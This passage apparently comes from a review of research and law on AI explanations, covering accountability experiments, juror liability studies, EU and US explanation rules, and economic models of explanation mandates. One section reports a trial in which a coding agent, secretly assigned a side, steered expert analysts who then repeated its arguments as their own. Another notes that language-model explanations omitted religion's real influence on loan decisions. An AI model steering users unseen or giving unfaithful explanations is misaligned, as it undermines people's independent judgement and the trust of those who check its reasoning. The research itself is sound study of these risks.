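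Explanation was usually the lower priority in both kinds of preference. When participants in Nussberger and colleagues' studies had to rank accuracy and explanation, they usually put accuracy first. Chan's participants wanted the prediction far more often than the reasons behind it.

Some of the remaining difference may not be a contradiction, because a person can want explanations to exist without wanting to read each one. A tenant, for example, may want the landlord to keep fire-safety records so that somebody can check them, but never ask to see them. This wish shows up in surveys about how important it is for an AI to be explainable, but not in click counts.

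"Stakes" also means different things in these experiments. Nussberger and colleagues raised the stakes for the people affected by the AI's decision, and participants said explanations became more important. Chan raised the stakes for the person making the decision, and participants became less likely to look at the explanation. Both results could hold for the same loan, with the applicant wanting reasons because so much depends on the decision and the officer with a bonus preferring not to see them. This is one argument for requiring explanations by law instead of leaving them to the officer's choice.

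These studies don't show that people misreport their preferences, because the people who rated the importance of explanations were not the ones who had the chance to open them, and the two groups had different roles. The choices in the buyer experiment also had no consequences, so they are closer to survey answers than to purchases. A bank could compare stated preferences with behavior directly by surveying its loan officers and then counting how often each one opens an explanation over the following months. It would have to hide the count from the officers, because an officer who expects someone to look at the record may start opening explanations without reading them.

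## Experiments on holding the decision-maker accountable

Loan officers who know the bank records their work may also decide differently depending on what they must answer for. Under process accountability, officers must justify how they reached a decision, for instance by showing what they checked before accepting a "high risk" label. Under outcome accountability, the bank rewards or punishes them based on the decision's outcome, such as whether the borrower repays.

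A loan officer whom the bank judges only on repayments can follow an accurate AI without understanding it, but one who has to justify how they reached a decision needs reasons, which an opaque recommendation doesn't provide. An explanation may help this officer check the case properly, or it may only give them a reason to record when they refuse a loan.

### When accountability makes people more careful

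Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of psychological research and concluded that having to answer for a judgement improves thinking only under rather narrow conditions. People must know that they will have to answer for it before they form an opinion, because those who find out afterwards tend to defend what they have already decided. They also should not know the audience's views, because they tend to adopt them. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the judgement.

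A bank that uses AI can easily break these conditions. If a manager complains whenever a loan officer overrides the AI, officers know which answer the manager prefers. An officer who learns of an audit after refusing a loan will look for reasons to support the refusal, and the AI's explanation is a convenient source.

Process accountability doesn't suit every task. In three experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each cue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on another. It encouraged people to work out what each cue contributes, which is little help if the contributions don't simply add up. In lending, for example, a recent job change may be a bad sign for one applicant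 but a good sign for another who has moved to a permanent post. Feature attributions list each feature's contribution separately, so an officer who uses them to justify a decision may overlook how one feature changes the meaning of another.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that favour process accountability but also criticises blind spots in that research. Laboratory results may not carry over to an office, where people answer to colleagues and clients they will meet again. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

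The first experiments on accountability and automated advice used flight simulators. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) counted two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction even though more reliable information contradicts it. Participants made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

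The result with professional pilots was weaker. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable and not others, which had no significant effect on performance. Performance was related instead to whether the pilots said they felt accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern: students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so these findings aren't evidence that a new rule would make careless pilots careful. Professionals may also feel accountable already, which would leave an experimenter little to add.

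### Pressure and explanations in the same experiment

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both pressure and explanations. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people working alone are right only about 55% of the time. Each participant judged 24 reviews, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half of the reviews. One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME. A third read a narrative explanation from ChatGPT, which had not produced the verdict and could also have written an explanation for the opposite one.

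Every participant worked under three payment schemes, each for eight reviews:

- 50 cents for each right answer
- 50 cents for each right answer and a loss of 80 cents for each wrong one
- 50 cents for each right answer given within 30 seconds

The penalty raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30. Haduong and Smith expected this to make people use the advice more sensibly, but if anything people used it less sensibly. Among participants who read narratives, the rate of switching to correct advice fell 5%, and the rate of sticking with a correct first answer against wrong advice fell 8%. Among those who saw no explanation, the rate of sticking with a correct first answer fell 6%.

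These changes are small for the amount of data. Each group had only about 220 chances per payment scheme to hold firm against wrong advice, so the difference between two schemes could easily be off by 4 or 5 points. Haduong and Smith found no reliable effect of pressure on either rate in their regressions. Pressure did affect accuracy, mainly because the time limit lowered it. People with a timer on the screen spent about 20 seconds on each review instead of 30, though they were allowed the full 30.

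Haduong and Smith found that, in the groups with explanations, people under time pressure switched to correct advice less often and gave up correct answers more often. These results don't fit their suggestion that the time limit made people rely more on the AI. Hurried people seem instead to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. The screeners at MIT Solve, who also worked against a timer, may have had the same trouble.

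The narratives slightly raised accuracy, even though they were unrelated to how the AI had reached its verdict. Perhaps it is harder to write a convincing case for a wrong verdict, so a weak argument served as a warning.

Financial stakes and time pressure are a weak form of accountability. Participants did not have to defend their answers, and a guaranteed wage of $20 an hour may have softened the penalty. Still, the experiment is one of very few to vary pressure and explanations together, and it found no evidence that higher stakes make people use explanations better.

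### Having to justify an estimate

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, come closer to recreating the pressure of facing a reviewer. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and the prices of similar houses. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it in a small business loan application, where someone else would examine it. After making a first estimate, participants saw a valuation from either an algorithm or a human estate agent and then gave a final estimate.

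The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between the advice and the first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says $300,000, sees a valuation of $340,000 and settles on $320,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

People relied on the algorithm more when they had to report the value than when they were deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny like algorithms because they look objective. In a further experiment that supports this, participants whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than participants whose goal was to be accurate. An officer who follows an AI for this reason is choosing the decision easiest to defend, which may not be the one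 most likely to be right.

The researchers also told some participants the adviser's accuracy rate, which was high but not perfect. This increased reliance on the human adviser in both situations. It also increased reliance on the algorithm when people were deciding whether to sell, but much less when they had to report the value. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that this is because accountable people pay more attention to the errors that an imperfect rate implies. A simpler explanation may be that people reporting a value already relied heavily on the algorithm, so they had less room to rely on it more.

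The two situations differ in more than accountability, since a loan applicant benefits from a high valuation, while someone deciding whether to sell benefits from an accurate one. Weight of advice measures only how far people followed the adviser, so the experiment also can't show whether accountability improved their estimates.

Accountability might do more good where people use advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in an experiment that Dutch participants were more inclined to adopt advice when it matched their stereotypes. This is dangerous in public administration, because an official can follow the AI's advice against members of a disadvantaged group and overrule it for everyone else, while appearing to use judgement throughout. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to repeat the experiment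 with some participants made accountable before they decide, on the theory that this would reduce the bias. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that accountability should help only if officials don't think their superiors share the stereotype.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have a study under way with two planned experiments of about 400 people each. In the first, participants will forecast demand for products, and either the participant or a separate team of analysts will be responsible for the AI's errors. The second will separate the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI. The registered end date is December 2027.

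None of these three designs varies whether the AI gives reasons, and few experiments vary both that and accountability to another person. Testing whether explanations are more useful to people who must answer for a decision requires four groups, with and without reasons, and with and without an interview in which participants have to defend their decisions. If accountable people use reasons to check the advice, the interview should reduce their acceptance of wrong advice most when reasons are shown. If they use reasons as ready-made justifications, the interview should increase their acceptance of wrong advice, and their answers should resemble the AI's text. Hunsicker and colleagues' study can't answer this question, because its buyers had to justify only their choice of system.

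### Liability and blame

Several researchers have studied how jurors would judge a doctor who used AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which treatment harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants held the physician less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave no similar protection.

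The second result is more striking because standard care is normally a doctor's best defence. Suppose that giving standard care lowers a doctor's liability by s, that following the AI lowers it by f, and that the two effects add up. Following an AI that recommends standard care then lowers liability by s + f compared with overruling it, while overruling an AI that recommends unusual care lowers liability by only s − f compared with following it. If s − f is close to zero, jurors must give following the AI roughly as much weight as giving standard care.

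In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. Jurors who learned how often such alerts are false were more lenient toward the radiologist.

This gives a radiologist a reason to act on alerts they believe are false. In an invented example, a follow-up scan does 1 unit of harm, counting money and trouble, and a missed tumour does 20. The scan is worth ordering if the chance of a tumour is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If overruling an alert raises the harm of a missed tumour to 30 for the radiologist, the threshold falls to 3.3%. Patients whose chance of a tumour is between 3.3% and 5% then get a scan that protects the radiologist more than it helps them. This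 motive differs from the concern for reputation in Li and colleagues' model, although both can make a doctor decide against their own medical judgement.

Explaining an alert might change these incentives. A radiologist who can show that the alert was based on an old scar has a defence for overruling it. If the alert came without a reason, the jury learns only that the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. But dismissing a correct and specific reason would look worse in court than dismissing an unexplained alert. These experiments compared accepting advice with overruling it, but did not compare explained with unexplained advice, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

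Explanations could also shift blame. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that people may come to see an AI that explains itself as an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. They also worry that people will blame patients and others affected by a decision, mistakenly believing that someone who receives an explanation has control over the decision.

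*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested how 1,153 participants across three studies reacted to harm caused by AI. Whether the AI was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed the AI, its developers or its users. This is evidence against a large shift in blame, at least among people who read a short description of a harm. Matschak and colleagues found that people who considered the AI more transparent held it more responsible, but their participants had used the advice themselves. An explanation may make an officer feel less responsible without making the officer seem less responsible to others. In Chan's experiment, onlookers were willing to punish people who had chosen not to know.

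Calling an AI an employee can have a similar effect on the people who use it. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment in which roughly 1,200 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were identical, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced them and another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had. According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. They also held individual people less accountable for errors, by 9 percentage points, and the AI more accountable, by 8. The managers may have checked less because they felt less responsible, but the label could also have changed both independently, for instance by suggesting that ALEX-3 was more capable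 than a tool.

### What a justification reveals

Process accountability depends on being able to learn something from the reasons people give. A trial at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, casts doubt on whether we can. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped farms, then recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

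The analysis involved choices on which competent people can differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them.

| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for other differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
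| Weighting | By how much each farm produces | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

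Participants sided with their agent on 86% of the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of cases, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

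The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This is not very reassuring, because in an exploratory analysis the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst can reach the recommendation independently and still be influenced by the agent, because the agent's preferences shaped the estimate behind it.

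None of this is overreliance as defined earlier, since both options were reasonable and there was no wrong advice to follow. The agent also seems to have been useful. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The concern is who made the choices. If many analysts use the same agent, its preferences could make them agree for no good reason. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

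Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to justify their choices. In their answers, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Participants may not have been hiding anything. Someone who has to explain why they compared changes over time will naturally give a statistical reason, and if the agent's argument convinced them, that reason is sincere. Others may have followed the agent to save effort and repeated its argument when they needed a reason. A supervisor who read the answers could not tell who had been convinced and who had only gone along. The coin flips revealed an influence that most of the written reasons left out, as the removal test did for language models in Zhou and colleagues' quiz experiment.

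People also leave out influences when they explain decisions made without AI. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as students' valuations. The students admitted the influence, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

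The Anthropic trial can't show how much of the agent's influence came from its arguments, because no group had an agent that stated a preference without arguing for it. Participants might have followed an unexplained preference almost as often, as at MIT Solve, where most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation alone. The agent in the Anthropic trial also wrote the code, so participants may have accepted its choice because that was the quickest way to finish.

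There are other reasons for caution. All participants worked on the same task with artificial data, in a field that was new to them, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in data analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent told to argue for one side may also be more persuasive than one in ordinary use. However, a 72-point effect is far too large for these weaknesses to explain away.

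For a bank or hospital, a written justification proves less when the AI supplies good arguments. The bank could ask officers to record their own view before they see the AI's advice, and keep a copy of that advice. An auditor could then see whether the officer had changed their mind, and compare their reasons with the AI's. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's opinion first or give the best argument for each option. Giving both sides also looked promising in Palod and colleagues' small exam experiment.

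### Defending a decision that the AI made

Some employees must answer for decisions they do not control. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. As part of the study, researchers followed a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. An AI system there approved or refused loans, and loan officers could not overrule it. The officers no longer made the decisions, but they still had to explain them to customers and answer for them.

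The system gave the officers a few bullet points with the rules behind each refusal. Many officers could not make sense of these. For example, the system might give an "unstable financial situation" as the reason for refusing a customer with a steady income and no open loans. Admitting confusion would have undermined the officers' standing as experts, so they hid the AI's role and offered reasons a banker would traditionally give, such as a weak credit history or stricter income requirements because of inflation. These reasons were not necessarily related to the refusal.

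Customers often noticed. They left confused when the reasons did not fit their own finances, and several said officers had seemed unsure when asked follow-up questions. Some moved to another bank. By contrast, recruiters at a consumer goods company, whom the researchers observed between 2018 and 2022, enthusiastically adopted an AI tool for assessing candidates. The researchers think such differences depend largely on whom employees answer to and whom they have to convince.

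The field study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether better explanations or the power to overrule the AI would have made officers more candid. But it shows how an unfaithful explanation can reach an applicant even when the system reports its rules correctly. The bank had explained every refusal to its officers, but many of them could neither understand the explanations nor pass them on.

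## Laws that require explanations, and models of what they do

Many of the German bank's customers heard reasons that may have been unrelated to why the AI refused them. European and American laws entitle many refused applicants to a more accurate explanation. Other rules concern the loan officer or doctor who receives an AI's recommendation. Several of these rules changed in 2025 and 2026.

| Who receives the explanation | Rule | What they should receive | Status in December 2026 |
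|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Meaningful information about how an automated decision came about | In force |
| Affected person | EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, practical effect uncertain |
| Affected person | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The specific main reasons for refusing credit | In force, but the regulator has withdrawn some guidance on AI |
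| Decision-maker | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Enough information to interpret the AI's output, and the power to overrule it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Decision-maker | US test of independent review for medical software | The basis of each recommendation, as a condition of an exemption | New guidance since January 2026 |

### Refused applicants in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 lets that person ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" means in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

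An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least adequate reasons why it could not. The court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company must do in practice. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on its judgment, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

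This amounts to a demand for faithful explanations. A language model's plausible account of a refusal would not meet it if the decision was actually made in some other way. The Court also suggests telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the loan would have been approved if repayments took 35% of income instead of 45%. Someone with access to the model can check such a statement by changing the figure and running the model again. But several statements of this kind may be true of one refusal, and the bank chooses which to send. It could mention the applicant's debts and leave out that a different postcode would also have led to approval.

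The Court considers the algorithm itself neither concise nor intelligible enough to serve as an explanation. Most applicants would learn nothing about their own case from a formula with 500 variables. A company that claims a trade secret must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

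The GDPR is less useful when a person makes the final decision, because Article 22 covers only decisions that are fully automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant's right to an explanation can therefore depend on how heavily the loan officer relied on the AI, which the applicant cannot observe.

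### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was meant to cover decisions that people make with an AI's help. The affected person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, explains that the organisation using the AI must answer, even when a person makes the final decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, but not critical infrastructure such as water supply and road traffic. It is unclear whether a bank could comply by stating that the AI rated an applicant "high risk" and that the loan officer agreed, without saying why the AI gave that rating.

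In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* it keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that the EU has extended every deadline, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the remaining provisions began to apply in August.

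Even so, an applicant may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in a section postponed until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it.

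The amended Article 111 seems to be a harder obstacle to overcome. It exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless the design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole Act, not just the postponed sections, and extends to later copies of the same model. A bank that keeps its present credit model unchanged could therefore claim to be outside Article 86 even after 2027. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

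The bank may also lack the information it needs. Agent Liability EU points out that banks are supposed to base their explanations on the instructions that the AI's maker supplies under Article 13, which the EU has postponed. The Omnibus resolves none of these questions, so someone refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies. The GDPR may change too, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of the wider Digital Omnibus package. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* predicts agreement on the parts still under negotiation in the first half of 2027.

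### Refused applicants in the United States

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require the lender's "adverse action notice" to state the specific main reasons, which must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

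The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how lenders must explain adverse credit decisions made with AI. According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), the Bureau's position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders that they may not pick a reason from the Bureau's sample list if it does not fit the case. Cooley gives the example of a lender that cuts off credit because of what a customer bought. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would have to name the type of shop, its location or the type of goods.

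The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. It has marked its web page for the 2023 circular as archived, and that circular's current status is unclear. Neither step changes the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. But they have lost some official guidance on how this requirement applies to a model with hundreds of variables.

The notices American lenders send can be less detailed than the explanation the EU Court described. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying whether, say, four months was too short or how much it mattered. An applicant who has just moved to a permanent job would learn that the job change might be worth disputing, but not whether a successful dispute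 would change the result.

### Rules for the people who use the recommendation

Article 13 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and overrule the system's output. Neither article clearly requires an explanation for each recommendation. A loan officer, for example, might receive an unexplained "high risk" label along with good figures on how often such labels are right, which could help the officer judge how far to follow the label.

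The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach. American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and one of the four conditions is that a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. No one has to provide that basis, but a maker who does so may avoid the cost of device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026, recommends that makers provide:

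- the software's purpose and the patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs, and why that information is relevant
- a plain-language account of how the makers developed the algorithm, on what data, and how it performed in clinical studies
- relevant details of the patient at hand, including missing or corrupted data

Most of these items describe the software as a whole. The last one comes closest to explaining a single recommendation. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to their patient. A warning that a laboratory value is missing could be very useful to a doctor who has the result on paper.

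The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, however well its recommendations are explained. Tools that read X-rays, brain scans or photographs of moles, like those in most of the medical experiments, therefore still count as devices. A program that recommends a drug based on test results and a diagnosis might qualify for the exemption.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the review condition either, because the FDA thinks doctors probably won't have time to examine the basis for its advice. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble might be exempt, while one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours would not be. MIT Solve's screeners, who worked against a timer, illustrate the concern about time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not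 explained when a decision counts as urgent.

According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the new guidance also relaxes the requirement that exempt software offer a list of options. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. The radiology experiment gives little reason to object to this change, since radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses benefited least from the AI.

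The review condition assumes that doctors who can see the basis of a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. This is doubtful, because in many of the experiments people followed the AI more when they saw its reasons, including when it was wrong. The FDA suggests that some makers may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors accept.

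### A model of competing firms

Two formal models examine what explanation rules do to a market. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, consider two firms, such as online lenders, that compete on quality, price and explanations. Each customer compares what the firms offer using the formula

benefit = θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

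Here q is the firm's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the loss from an unsatisfactory explanation. The distance d measures how poorly the firm's way of explaining suits the customer, and t sets the size of the loss from a poor fit. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 (no explanation) to 1 (a full explanation, which removes the loss).

The government sets ξ and wants to maximise total welfare, the sum of the firms' profits and the customers' benefits. It can either oblige both firms to explain at that level or let each choose between that level and nothing. The firms then choose their quality, which costs β × q², and finally their prices. The model makes several assumptions:

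- Explanations cost nothing to produce and do not make the AI less accurate.
- Customers always prefer more explanation.
- Nobody uses explanations to copy or trick the AI.
- Every customer buys from one of the firms.

A mandate at a well-chosen level generally produces at least as much welfare as optional explanations. If customers care little about explanations, the two policies produce equal welfare, and a government could save the expense of enforcement by leaving explanations optional. When customers care a lot and the firms explain in different ways, at most one firm, the one with the higher quality, explains voluntarily. A mandate then brings explanations to the other firm's customers.

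Mohammadi and colleagues argue that requiring full explanations can leave everyone worse off. Suppose one lender's explanations suit salaried workers and another's suit the self-employed. Each can charge its own group a little more. As both explain more fully, this difference shrinks, so they compete harder on price and their profits fall. The paper finds that at full explanation (ξ = 1) the firms may lose money and leave the market, which would deprive customers of both the product and the explanation. In such cases, the best mandate requires less than full explanation.

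This result seems doubtful even under the model's own assumptions. At ξ = 1 the explanation term is zero for every customer, so the firms differ only in quality and price. Mohammadi and colleagues' solution for firms that compete on quality gives both firms a profit in this case, 4/81β for the better firm and 2/81β for the other. They rule this outcome out when β × t is above 4/9, but t no longer affects any customer's choice once explanations are full. The idea that explanations can intensify price competition is plausible, but the model supports the headline claim less strongly than the title suggests.

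Customers in this model also benefit because they like explanations that suit them, whether or not they can use the explanations to correct an error. Welfare in this sense has little to do with good decisions, so the model can't show whether a mandate would lead banks to refuse fewer good borrowers.

### A model of a regulator who cannot read the algorithm

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies an explanation meant for a regulator. A lender builds a credit score that predicts repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups or scores that stay accurate in a recession. The score is too complex for the regulator to understand in full, so the regulator sees only a simple description of it, a linear regression of the score on a few variables.

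The regulator has two options. One is to allow only simple models, which it can understand and control completely. The other is to allow any model and set limits on the simple description. In that case, the regulator controls how the few described variables affect the score, and the lender does as it likes with everything else. If the two want different scores for the same applicants, the second option is better for the regulator exactly when

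error in describing (lender's ideal score − regulator's ideal score) < error in describing the regulator's ideal score

Each error is the smallest average squared error that a regression on a few variables can achieve. In other words, the regulator should allow complex models if its disagreement with the lender is easier to describe than the score the regulator wants.

One of Blattner and colleagues' examples has two variables, past default and whether the applicant has a home-equity credit line. A credit line is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a recession. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender would add 2 points to an applicant's score for having one, while the cautious regulator would add only 1.5. A simple model based on past default alone adds nothing, which is 1.5 points from what the regulator wants. A complex model whose description covers only past default adds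 2 points, which is just 0.5 away, so the regulator should allow it. If the regulator wanted to subtract 2 points instead, the simple model would be 2 points off and the complex one 4, and the restriction to simple models would be better. (This leaves out any interaction between the two variables.)

The regulator can do better still by asking about the credit line, because it is the only thing the two sides disagree about. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explanation. Most tools instead pick the variables that best summarise the model's overall behaviour, but the lender and regulator may already agree on those. To reduce differences between ethnic groups, the best variables to ask about are those that best predict an applicant's group, even if others matter more for the score.

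A regulator doesn't need to restrict a lender to simple models if the two agree on how risky each applicant is but care about different kinds of applicant. A flexible model can predict well for all applicants, while a simple one gains accuracy for some at the expense of others and may predict best for those the lender cares about most.

Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on about 300,000 American credit files, each with 518 variables, of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They simulated a lender and a regulator concerned about differences between ethnic groups.

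| Policy | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple models only | about 3.5 |
| Any model, with a description that best summarises it | 0.9 |
| Any model, with a description targeted at group differences | close to 0 |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting repayment than the complex ones. A fully transparent model can therefore be less accurate and less fair than a well-supervised opaque one. In the version where the regulator worried about recessions, complex models again did better, in both good and bad economic conditions.

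The gains come from the regulator's power to make the lender change the score. A description alone would have left the gap at 4.5 points. The simulated regulator also knows as much about borrowers as the lender does, which overstates what real regulators know, and it knows what it and the lender disagree about. A regulator who asks about ethnic differences might miss a lender taking too much risk. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and places of residence, so the gaps are approximate.

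Neither model includes a loan officer who reads a recommendation and decides whether to follow it, so both leave out the reputational harm that showing reasons causes in Li and colleagues' model.

### Arguments over a duty to explain

The main argument for a duty to explain is that people can't contest a decision without knowing its grounds. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against them can prove the bank's record wrong if they did pay. Critics can reply that many stated reasons don't reflect how the decision was made, or are not passed on, as at the German bank. This is a good objection to a duty that any plausible text would satisfy, but if someone checks compliance, it is weaker against the EU Court's standard, which requires companies to explain the procedure they actually used.

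One person's explanation is poorly suited to revealing discrimination, although supporters also hope explanations will do this. In the simulated loan decisions described earlier, religion seldom appeared in the language model's explanations, even when it had changed the result. Comparing many decisions reveals discrimination more reliably, but a refused applicant has only their own. If a lender approves about half of its applicants, it takes about 1,000 applications from each group before a gap of 4.5 percentage points in approval rates is twice its standard error.

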